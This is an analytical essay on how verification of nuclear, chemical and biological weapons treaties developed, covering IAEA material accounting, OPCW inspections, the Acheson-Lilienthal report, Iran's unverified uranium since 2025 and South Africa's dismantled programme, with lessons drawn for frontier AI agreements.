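# How the spread of expertise shaped the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements, and what follows for frontier AI

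## What inspectors can check: materials, sites, records and people

Verification is how the parties to an agreement, or a body acting for them, judge whether each party is complying. States have arranged it very differently for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material in civilian use and sends inspectors to measure it. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations from governments and checks them at military and industrial sites, with an inspectorate of about 100. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectorate. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil,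 Barnett and colleagues, 2024), it relies on states' commitments and on information they choose to share.

A common explanation for the difference is expertise diffusion, meaning how widely people and countries hold the skills that a weapon needs. On this account, few people could build a nuclear weapon, so inspectors could concentrate on a few scarce things. Competent chemists and microbiologists worked in every industrial country, so negotiators settled for declarations and plant inspections in the chemical treaty and no verification in the biological one. Researchers now use these treaties as models for agreements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the work of building them). Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. If widespread expertise does rule out strong verification, frontier AI is a poor candidate for it, because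 its specialists publish their methods and change employers.

### The treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons, but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*).

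The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which followed in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Its members meet at review conferences and take up suspicions through consultation, but they have no agency to investigate them. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it.

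The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons outright and requires members to destroy their stocks and production plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists the OPCW's procedures as assessing declarations, inspecting declared sites, conducting challenge inspections on request, and investigating alleged use.

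The scarcity of experts does not easily explain which treaties got inspectors. When states concluded the BWC in 1972, IAEA inspectors had been in the field for ten years, so negotiators knew what an inspectorate was, but they did not create one. In 1993 states created an inspectorate for the chemical treaty, although chemists were hardly rarer then than microbiologists had been in 1972.

### Declarations and inspections

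Inspection usually starts from a declaration, a state's formal statement of its relevant materials, sites or activities. A new member of the CWC has 30 days to submit one, according to the OPCW. A state that accepts full nuclear safeguards must send the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material covered, within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect.

Inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. Suppose a state declares 40 kilograms of plutonium in a single store. If inspectors measure 40 kilograms there, they have shown that the declaration is correct. But if the state keeps another 10 kilograms in an undeclared building, the declaration is incomplete, and measurements at the declared store will not reveal this. After undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states with full safeguards agreements,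 the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check completeness as well as correctness. The programme led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state provides more information and opens more places to inspectors.

Routine inspections mostly check whether a state's declarations are correct. At a nuclear facility, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own records and verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, though it can make some visits unannounced. At a chemical plant, the visit opens with a briefing of no more than three hours on the site's activities and its safety and confidentiality rules. Inspectors then have a right of unimpeded access within their mandate, and may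 ask questions and examine records, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under the CWC, a member state can request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a site it suspects in another member state, whether or not the site has been declared. The power is broad, but no member used it in the convention's first five years. A law article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, when it instead launched airstrikes a week after the chemical attack in Douma. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not make such requests when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the special inspection, which the IAEA itself can start if it finds a state's information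 inadequate. But it must consult the state first, and it needs the state's agreement to enter additional locations. Both systems are weak at checking whether a state has declared everything, for political reasons as much as technical ones.

### What there is to look at

Inspectors can be most exact about material, which they can count, weigh, sample and seal. The IAEA uses thresholds called significant quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Each is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. An operator can cheat by replacing missing fuel with dummies, or by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, which is why the IAEA sometimes inspects two plants at once. A more basic limit is that counting only helps if the material is hard to replace. Bacteria regrow from a small sample, so a count may be worthless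 within days.

Sites and equipment stay in place, and large ones are hard to hide. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States kept thirty inspectors at a missile plant in Votkinsk for thirteen years, first in the Soviet Union and then in Russia. They checked each departing truck for a type of missile that the treaty banned, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. This worked because the missile was large and had no civilian use. A vaccine plant is harder to verify, since the vessels that grow a vaccine strain could grow a weapons agent next month. Inspectors can compare a building with its declared design and notice rooms or pipes that do not fit, but they cannot tell from the equipment what the owner intends to do with it. They may not see everything either, because under the Additional Protocol a state can ask for "managed access", which lets it shield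 commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons.

Records let inspectors investigate past events that left nothing to measure. Inspectors can also cross-check operating logs, shipping papers and purchase orders, which is especially useful when different people hold them. The IAEA compares the exports that one country reports with the imports that another reports, and sends governments a quarterly list of transfers that do not match. But records can be forged. A plant can overstate what it shipped or discarded, or understate what it received or produced, so that its books balance while material disappears. This is easier if the forger controls every copy than if the false records must also agree with a foreign supplier's.

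People can explain what a programme was for, and they may know about undeclared buildings. Under the CWC's rules for suspected chemical attacks, reproduced in Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, inspectors have the right to interview victims, the medical staff who treated them, and eyewitnesses. Some of the most important leads have come from people outside any inspection system. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological programme, and in 2002 an exiled opposition group made Iran's secret nuclear work public, after which IAEA inspectors went in. But witnesses can lie, be afraid, or know only their own part of a project. Inspectors also cannot measure a physicist's knowledge the way they can weigh material, and knowing where she lives does not tell them what she is working on.

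People-based verification covers interviews, staff lists, whistleblowers and the tracking of specialists. Inspectors can use people to find material, as when they interview an engineer about a missing drum of uranium, or they can treat skill itself as the thing under control, as when they keep a register of engineers and where each one now works. Only the register fits the idea that rare expertise shapes verification, because inspectors use interviews wherever there is something to find out.

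### Dual use and tacit knowledge

Many of the things inspectors look at are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The CWC's negotiators dealt with this by writing purpose into the definition of a weapon. Article II, in the text hosted by the legal database PacLII, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided the types and quantities fit those purposes. Whether a drum of phosgene is legal can therefore depend on what it is intended for. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so finding it in bulk is almost enough on its own to show that it is a weapon. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress,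 pointed out that how far an item can feasibly be controlled depends on how many other uses it has.

Knowledge also comes in two forms. Explicit knowledge can be written down, as in a drawing, a formula or a parts list. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and from other practitioners, and that documents do not fully convey. A published protocol may give every ingredient and temperature for growing a microbe, but a technician who has done it fifty times can also recognise a culture that is about to fail, and may be unable to explain how. Inspectors can copy or seal a document, though they can seldom be sure that no other copy exists. They cannot copy or seal a technician's skill. This matters for the expertise claim because tacit skill keeps specialists scarce even after the documents leak, so a government may hold the blueprints and still lack anyone who can make the design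 work.

### Scarce people and scarce ingredients

The claim that expertise explains the three regimes conflates a shortage of people who know how to make the weapon with a shortage of physical inputs, whether ingredients or the equipment to produce them. When the Office of Technology Assessment compared nuclear, biological and chemical programmes, it listed feed materials, scientific and technical personnel, design and engineering knowledge, and equipment as separate technical hurdles. A country can overcome one and still be stopped by another. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of both shortages, because they require specialists as well as fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which is very hard to produce. The strictness of the nuclear regime alone therefore does not show which shortage caused it.

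From the late 1980s, the IAEA planned the frequency and intensity of its inspections on the premise that it could not rule out, in any state, the capability to turn diverted material into a form usable in a weapon. It therefore treated every state as if it had the expertise, and focused on monitoring the material. Its newer plans, which it writes country by country, do take technical capabilities into account.

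Each explanation leads to different expectations, and particular cases can be held against them.

| What to look at | If scarce expertise shapes verification | If scarce material shapes verification |
|---|---|---|
| What states must declare | Specialists, their training and their movements, alongside sites | Stocks and flows of the scarce input, and the plants that can make it |
| What happens as the skills spread | Checks loosen, or states redesign them | Checks carry on while the input stays scarce |
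| When inspectors can close a case | Once they know what has become of the specialists | Once they have accounted for the input |
| Rare skills, common ingredients | Strict checks, aimed at people | Weak checks, or none |
| Common skills, rare ingredients | Weak checks, or none | Strict checks, aimed at the ingredients |

The last two rows matter most because the two explanations contradict each other there. Where skills and ingredients are both common, as in much of chemistry and biology, both explanations predict weak checks, so a weak regime supports both equally. Neither explains why the chemical treaty includes plant inspections and the biological treaty does not.

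The table does not cover a milder version of the expertise claim. Perhaps inspectors never needed to watch specialists because a shortage of them kept the number of plants low enough to make inspection affordable. This is plausible for the 1960s. But we would then expect the system to break down as civilian nuclear skills spread and plants multiplied. The inspection agency now covers more than 1,300 facilities and has not obviously broken down, though money and staff limit what it can do at each.

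Three treaties are also very few to draw a general rule from. Changes within one regime over time and the histories of single programmes are better tests than a comparison of the three, partly because the treaties differ in other ways that affect verification. For example, Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed way of verifying the BWC out of concern for proprietary information. That objection would have been just as strong if there had been a tenth as many microbiologists.

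## Why the IAEA counts fissile material and not nuclear scientists

The idea of controlling nuclear material while leaving the scientists alone is older than the IAEA. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. It included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks, they gave their answer in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known to historians as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

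### Uranium as the point of control

The consultants expected other countries to learn how to make a bomb. Some Americans argued that nobody else could match the technical experience and industry behind the wartime project. The consultants replied that the physics was "essentially a world-wide science", whose main findings competent scientists everywhere already knew, and that the necessary industry was the kind that countries build anyway to raise their standard of living.

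Acheson's committee estimated in its covering letter that the secret information negotiators would have to disclose at the outset might save a country as much as a year in building atomic weapons. The estimate was for a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build them within five years.

The consultants relied instead on the fact that uranium is "indispensable in the production of fissionable material on a scale large enough" for explosives or power. Control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from common materials such as clay or iron. A country that already has a fair amount of uranium can also use thorium to make more explosive material, so they proposed to control both. Rich deposits of either occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the area that anyone would have to watch. They expected research to keep advancing, but thought that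 physics offered "firm anchor points" for a system of control.

The consultants singled out material because they thought knowledge would spread and uranium would remain indispensable, which counts against the claim that scarce expertise shaped nuclear verification. But they were also reassured by the "vast scientific and industrial effort" that a bomb required, and they did not say how much of that effort was skill and how much was industrial plant.

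The consultants were equally sure that inspection alone would fail. Reactors and separation plants operate in much the same way whether their product goes to a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, or they could miss a plant that ran on an unfamiliar principle. Few able scientists would want a career in auditing, and the consultants called the motive for doing such work "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

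The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments, and it would be "especially important to check the location and employment of scientists", probably including students. The consultants gave this as a reason not to depend on inspection. They expected such questioning to cause friction in any country, and thought Americans would find it as obnoxious as anyone else. The idea of tracking specialists therefore came up at the very beginning, and the consultants objected to its intrusiveness rather than to the number of physicists.

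The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work out of national hands. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that made fissile material. Any other uranium mine would be illegal, so inspectors could treat its opening as a warning, or "red light", without having to guess its purpose.

The United States put a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. When states founded the IAEA in 1957, they adopted the approach the consultants had trusted least, in which governments kept their mines and plants and the agency carried out inspections. The IAEA's 1972 template for safeguards under the NPT, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), even excludes mining and ore processing. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure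 enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

### How far published knowledge goes

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American centres for nuclear weapons design, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the worry about which country would get the bomb next. It asked three young physicists with doctorates, but no weapons experience or access to classified information, to design a nuclear explosive. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

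The experiment supports the consultants' expectation that knowledge would spread, but it covered only design. The physicists did not have to obtain fissile material, manufacture parts or test anything.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that documents are not enough to build a nuclear weapon. They interviewed American weapons designers, who described a judgement they had acquired over years of designing and testing alongside older colleagues. They also noted that the Soviet Union had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos and Britain had scientists who had worked there, yet both took longer than the Americans to get from a full programme to a first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped practising and training successors,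 the skill could fade until states would have to reinvent much of it.

The interviews are better evidence for this than the history. Britain and the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and extract plutonium, so their delays may reflect a shortage of material as much as a shortage of skill. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, experienced designers are few, and an inspector would learn something from knowing where they are. But the inspector could not treat a country without them as safe, because a new team can learn, and can do much of that learning in offices that contain no nuclear material.

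### How material accounting works

The IAEA's aim, set in 1972, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of being caught. Its main tool is accounting for the material, supported by seals and cameras.

The agency first divides each plant into material balance areas, using design information from the state. An area can be a whole site or a single workshop, as long as everything that enters and leaves can be measured and the material inside can be inventoried. The operator measures and records each batch of material. The state reports changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. The operator also takes a physical inventory periodically, and the state sends the agency a material balance within 30 days of it.

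Inspectors then test these figures. They check the records, make their own measurements, and check the calibration of the instruments. They also watch the operator take samples, and they obtain duplicates for analysis. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras record movements, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

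The calculation itself is simple:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

A workshop that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 150 kg and ships 140 kg should have 210 kg on its books at the end. If the stocktaking finds 208 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but plutonium also sticks to pipes and filters, some goes out in waste, and every instrument has an error. The figure can be negative when the stocktaking finds more than the books show. The agency's formal conclusion for each area therefore gives the amount unaccounted for and its limits of accuracy.

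How accurate the accounts need to be depends on how much material a bomb-maker would need. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, and they are shorter for material that a state could turn into bomb parts faster. According to the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*, the standard goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

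### What a large plant can lose without anyone noticing

Measurement errors grow with the amount of material that a plant handles. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the scale for which Japan designed its Rokkasho plant. If the uncertainty of the annual balance (one standard deviation) is 1 per cent, or 80 kg, the unaccounted-for figure will differ from zero by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three, even if nobody takes anything.

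Inspectors have to decide how large a figure should raise an alarm. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides on safeguards, cites the IAEA's glossary for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this puts the threshold at 1.65 standard deviations, which here is 132 kg. Now suppose that someone takes exactly 132 kg. Errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it, so the alarm goes off only half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.65 standard deviations:

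**smallest loss reliably detected = (1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 3.3 × 80 kg ≈ 260 kg**

That is enough plutonium for about 33 significant quantities. If someone took a single significant quantity over the year, the balance would raise an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if nobody had taken anything. A small plant does far better with the same percentage error:

| Plutonium handled in a year | Uncertainty at 1% | Smallest loss reliably detected | In significant quantities |
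|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1 kg | 3.3 kg | 0.4 |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg | 4 |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | about 260 kg | about 33 |

At 1 per cent uncertainty, a plant can handle only about 240 kg a year before the smallest detectable loss exceeds one significant quantity.

More frequent balances help to some extent. If the large plant calculated a balance every month, each would cover about 670 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of around 22 kg. Someone who took a little each month would be harder to catch. Random errors partly cancel out over twelve balances, but the error from a scale that always reads slightly low adds up.

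This is why seals and cameras matter most at plants that handle powders and liquids. Fuel at most power reactors is easier to track because it comes in large, separate assemblies that an inspector can identify and count. The IAEA can therefore come close to tracking every gram in a store of fuel rods, but it falls well short of that at a big reprocessing plant.

States also limited how much inspection the agency could do. For a plutonium plant, INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspection at 30 person-days a year multiplied by the square root of the annual throughput in kilograms. For 8,000 kg, this comes to about 2,700 person-days a year, or nine inspectors working full time. The comparison with the 1946 estimate of 300 inspectors is rough, because that estimate was for a different kind of plant with inspection as the sole safeguard, but the gap is very large.

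### Proposals to question the scientists

By the late 1950s the nuclear powers had been producing fissile material for years. Verifying a disarmament treaty would have meant establishing how much they had made, which was harder than checking the annual balance. A 1 per cent error on 100 tonnes of plutonium leaves a tonne in doubt, which is 125 significant quantities. No inspector could expect to find a hidden stock of that size by searching a large country.

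Some researchers considered relying on people to reveal violations. *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), edited by Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, explored "inspection by the people". A secret weapons programme needs many workers, and an inspectorate could appeal to them to report it. The book included an international opinion poll on the idea. In *Non-Physical Inspection Techniques* (1961), Lewis Bohn, an American arms control analyst, examined the more direct method of questioning the officials and scientists who would have to know about a violation, perhaps using lie detectors.

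Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the bomb project in 1944 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, returned to the subject in the early 1990s. He proposed "societal verification", in which states that gave up nuclear weapons would pass laws giving every citizen the right and duty to report violations to an international body. He hoped that scientists and technicians in particular would come forward, and wanted the law to protect those who did.

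No nuclear treaty has adopted these proposals, although they address a real weakness in material accounting, which cannot reveal an undeclared plant. The people who work at such a plant know that it exists. The bigger the programme, the more people have to keep quiet, so the method should work best against the most dangerous violations. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, gave photographs and details of the country's weapons work to a British newspaper. Israel was not violating the NPT, because it had not joined, but an insider at an undeclared plant in a member state could expose a violation in the same way.

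Vanunu's case also shows what informants risk. Israeli agents abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. A treaty can require states to protect informants, but a state that is cheating still controls its own police. Inspectors who question scientists under such a government may hear only what officials have told the scientists to say.

Lie detectors would not solve this, even if they worked well. If inspectors tested 10,000 honest specialists with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate they accept for plutonium, they would wrongly suspect about 500 of them. After a plutonium alarm, the operator can clean out the pipes and measure again, but a physicist under suspicion has no comparable way to clear her name. There is also no "significant quantity" for skill, meaning a number of missing engineers at which inspectors should raise an alarm.

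The case against compulsory questioning is therefore strong even if nuclear skills are rare, because a small group of weapons designers is easier for inspectors to find but also easier for a government to coach. Rotblat's proposal is stronger, since informants can give inspectors a lead that physical evidence can then confirm or refute. But it cannot give regular assurance that nothing is wrong, because an absence of reports may mean that the state is complying or that people are afraid to speak.

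### What the agreements say about persons

Some authors credit the IAEA with a wide right to interview scientists, and the best support for this is Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding charter. The English text printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, gives inspectors access to "any person who by reason of his occupation deals with materials, equipment, or facilities" under safeguards. This is broad, but a theorist who works on warhead designs may deal with none of those things. The Statute's powers also apply only so far as they are relevant to a particular arrangement, so inspectors' access depends on the terms of each state's safeguards agreement.

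INFCIRC/153 is narrower, and its list of inspection methods does not include interviews. Inspectors may examine records, make independent measurements, check instruments, use seals and surveillance, and apply "other objective methods" that are technically feasible. On routine inspections they have access only to the records and to agreed points in the plant. They may ask the state to clarify its reports, and they may check the possible causes of unaccounted-for material, which is hard to do without talking to the staff. But they may not direct the staff to carry out any operation, and the state's representatives may accompany them throughout. The provisions on special inspections do not mention people either.

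The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA traces partly to the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, did not add a right to interview. Article 6 of the model text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lists the activities permitted at each type of location. They include visual observation, taking environmental samples, using radiation detectors, applying seals, and examining production and shipping records. Inspectors can use other "objective measures" only if the agency's board has agreed to them and the agency has consulted the state.

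The Protocol's preamble mentions the need to respect "the rights of individuals". Under Article 2, the agency can name a location outside a declared site that it thinks may be connected with the site's work. The state must then make every reasonable effort to provide "the identity of the person or entity carrying out such activities". This identifies who is working at a particular location but does not create a register of specialists. States must also declare certain research even when it uses no nuclear material, but the definition covers the production and processing of nuclear fuel, does not list weapon design, and excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research".

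Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, came to a similar conclusion while governments were negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Tehran. He wrote that the Additional Protocol does not specifically provide for interviews with scientists, though interviews could count as part of gathering information, and he wanted them limited to data on uranium and plutonium. The claim that the IAEA has a wide right to interview scientists therefore goes too far. The agency can ask to speak to a scientist and the state can agree, but neither INFCIRC/153 nor the Additional Protocol expressly obliges the state to produce one.

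If scarce expertise had shaped these agreements, states would presumably have to declare their specialists, and they do not. But scarce material may not be the whole explanation, because the IAEA's 1972 text also repeatedly limits the burden on states. Inspections must not hamper economic development, and the agency may request only the minimum information and must protect industrial secrets. West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian industries and no nuclear weapons, had pressed for such limits, and they would have had the same reasons to do so if nuclear engineers had been scarce.

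### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined during the 12-day war that followed. They bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel says it also killed more than ten senior nuclear scientists. One of the dead was Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Since the attacks, inspectors have been concerned with Iran's uranium more than with its scientists or plants.

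Before the war, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons. At 60 per cent, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story from November 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. At the time of the story, the agency was asking Iran for a special report on the uranium's location and condition. Safeguards agreements require states to submit such reports after events such as an attack.

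A year after the strikes, inspectors still could not measure Iran's enriched uranium. They would normally verify such a stockpile every month, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*, which covers the agency's June 2026 report. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and had hit more nuclear facilities. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* reports that the agency told Iran it could not suspend its obligations "under any circumstances".

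The IAEA's latest report went to member states on 13 November 2026. In it, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or say where another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium was. The agency was therefore "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". This closely follows the wording in INFCIRC/153 that allows the board to report a state to the UN Security Council. The board had already reported Iran in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

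Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that the failure to verify Iran's uranium stockpile is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. It also notes that the 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for one day in June 2025 and may no longer match what exists. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had not moved, but his inspectors cannot draw up a material balance from an impression.

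The gap includes a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the agency about on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to The Times of Israel, the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran is imperfect evidence for the importance of material. The IAEA's mandate is to account for uranium and plutonium, so it would ask about the uranium even if the scientists mattered more. The American position is better evidence because no safeguards agreement requires it. After the scientists' deaths, President Trump still insisted that Iran hand over its enriched uranium, as JNS reports. Iran also had many specialists left, and the Isfahan complex alone employs thousands of nuclear scientists, according to Castanet. However, Israel is unlikely to have targeted individual scientists if it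 had thought their skills were easy to replace.

The killings also raise an objection that Melman and Bohn did not face in this form. A register of the names, skills and workplaces of a country's nuclear specialists would help an air force as much as it would help an inspector. Iran already accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, so it seems very unlikely to hand over such a list.

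The United States is meanwhile trying to reach those people without Iran's consent. The State Department has offered $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. The Business Times reports that Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested it could draw IAEA inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering" for the Americans. Grossi replied in a letter that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

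## South Africa: reconstructing a dismantled nuclear programme from records and staff

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991. It remains the only state known to have made its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Unlike in Iran, where the IAEA has a figure for the enriched uranium but cannot find it, the inspectors in South Africa had access to the material from the start and had to find out whether there was any more.

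### The bombs and their dismantling

South Africa mined uranium, and in 1970 its government announced plans to enrich it. Scientists at the state's Atomic Energy Board also studied nuclear explosives, officially for mining, and had two test shafts dug at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite spotted the site on 30 July 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by Barletta and Ellington (1999), records that the Soviet Union told the United States and that South Africa abandoned the site under pressure. The government then gave the weapons work to Armscor, its arms manufacturer, which opened a hidden factory called Circle near Pretoria in 1981. A pilot enrichment plant beside the Pelindaba research centre supplied the highly enriched uranium.

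Participants disagree about parts of this history. Stumpf (1995), who ran the board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, writes that the aim changed from peaceful to military in about 1977. In *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), three IAEA officials who worked on the case, date the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, as Barletta and Ellington report. Stumpf also describes bombs leaving the factory at "an orderly pace" after 1982. But Kelley (2020), an American weapons engineer on the IAEA team, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that a safety fault prevented Armscor from completing any between 1982 and 1988. Inspectors could check the uranium without settling either dispute, because the plant's total output did not depend on what the government meant to do with it or when Armscor put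 it into a bomb.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the programme. The pilot plant closed in February 1990, and that July staff began taking the bombs apart one at a time, melting down the uranium and returning it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. According to Stumpf, the dismantling was "essentially complete" by then, although staff did not return the last uranium until the night of 5 September. The safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September.

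The agreement required South Africa to declare its nuclear material, but not to explain why it had produced the material. The country's first inventory therefore listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium without mentioning bombs. Other governments had long suspected a weapons programme, and in September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

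### Checking fifteen years of enrichment

The inspectors first drew up a material balance for uranium-235, comparing the amount fed into the plant with the amount in the enriched product and in the depleted uranium left over. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "an apparent discrepancy". The agency thought the plant's bookkeeping might explain it, because staff had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless.

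This was a serious gap, since most of the uranium-235 was in the depleted uranium. Stumpf writes that more than 270 cylinders of it held far more of the isotope than the bomb material did. The IAEA has kept the real quantities confidential, but invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose a plant turns 170 tonnes of natural uranium into 400 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent:

| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
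|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 170,000 kg | 0.711% | about 1,210 kg |
| Enriched product | 400 kg | 90% | 360 kg |
| Depleted uranium | 169,600 kg | 0.50% | about 850 kg |

If the depleted uranium actually contains 0.53 per cent, an error of 0.03 percentage points, the balance is off by about 50 kg, or two significant quantities.

The agency's enrichment specialist concluded that he could not answer the question from the balance. He described his alternative in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a recorded discussion between former inspectors at an American government laboratory. Using a hand calculator, he reconstructed how the plant had run over fifteen years, estimated its losses, and worked out how much highly enriched uranium it could reasonably have produced. He gave his figure before learning how much South Africa had declared, so the declaration could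 not influence his estimate.

The reconstruction depended on records that South Africa had no duty to keep. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for five years, but many of the ones used here dated from the mid-1970s. South Africa at first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors said these were not enough, and obtained its accounts, records of its electricity consumption and the history of uranium flows between plants.

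This enrichment process used so much electricity that power records could reveal whether the plant had secretly run during a reported stoppage. The inspectors could also compare power consumption with logs of which parts of the plant were working and with registers of what went in and came out. The IAEA found that these records agreed with one another and with the declared production. However, the electricity data began only in 1980, and the plant had already produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 until an accident in August 1979. For those nineteen months, the inspectors had to rely on the other records.

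Some of the missing uranium had been discarded as waste. Thousands of drums stood on a hill at Pelindaba, filled with depleted uranium, old filters and pieces of equipment. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, recalled in the PNNL discussion that inspectors wanted to measure a random sample of drums, but the back rows were hard to reach and there were cobras.

The inspectors also had to consider whether South Africa had forged the records. They took small samples of the documents to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink and all reached the same result. This ruled out logbooks written for the inspection, but it could not show that the operators had written the truth at the time. The specialist was confident that they had, because over thousands of entries he had learned to recognise the habits of individual operators.

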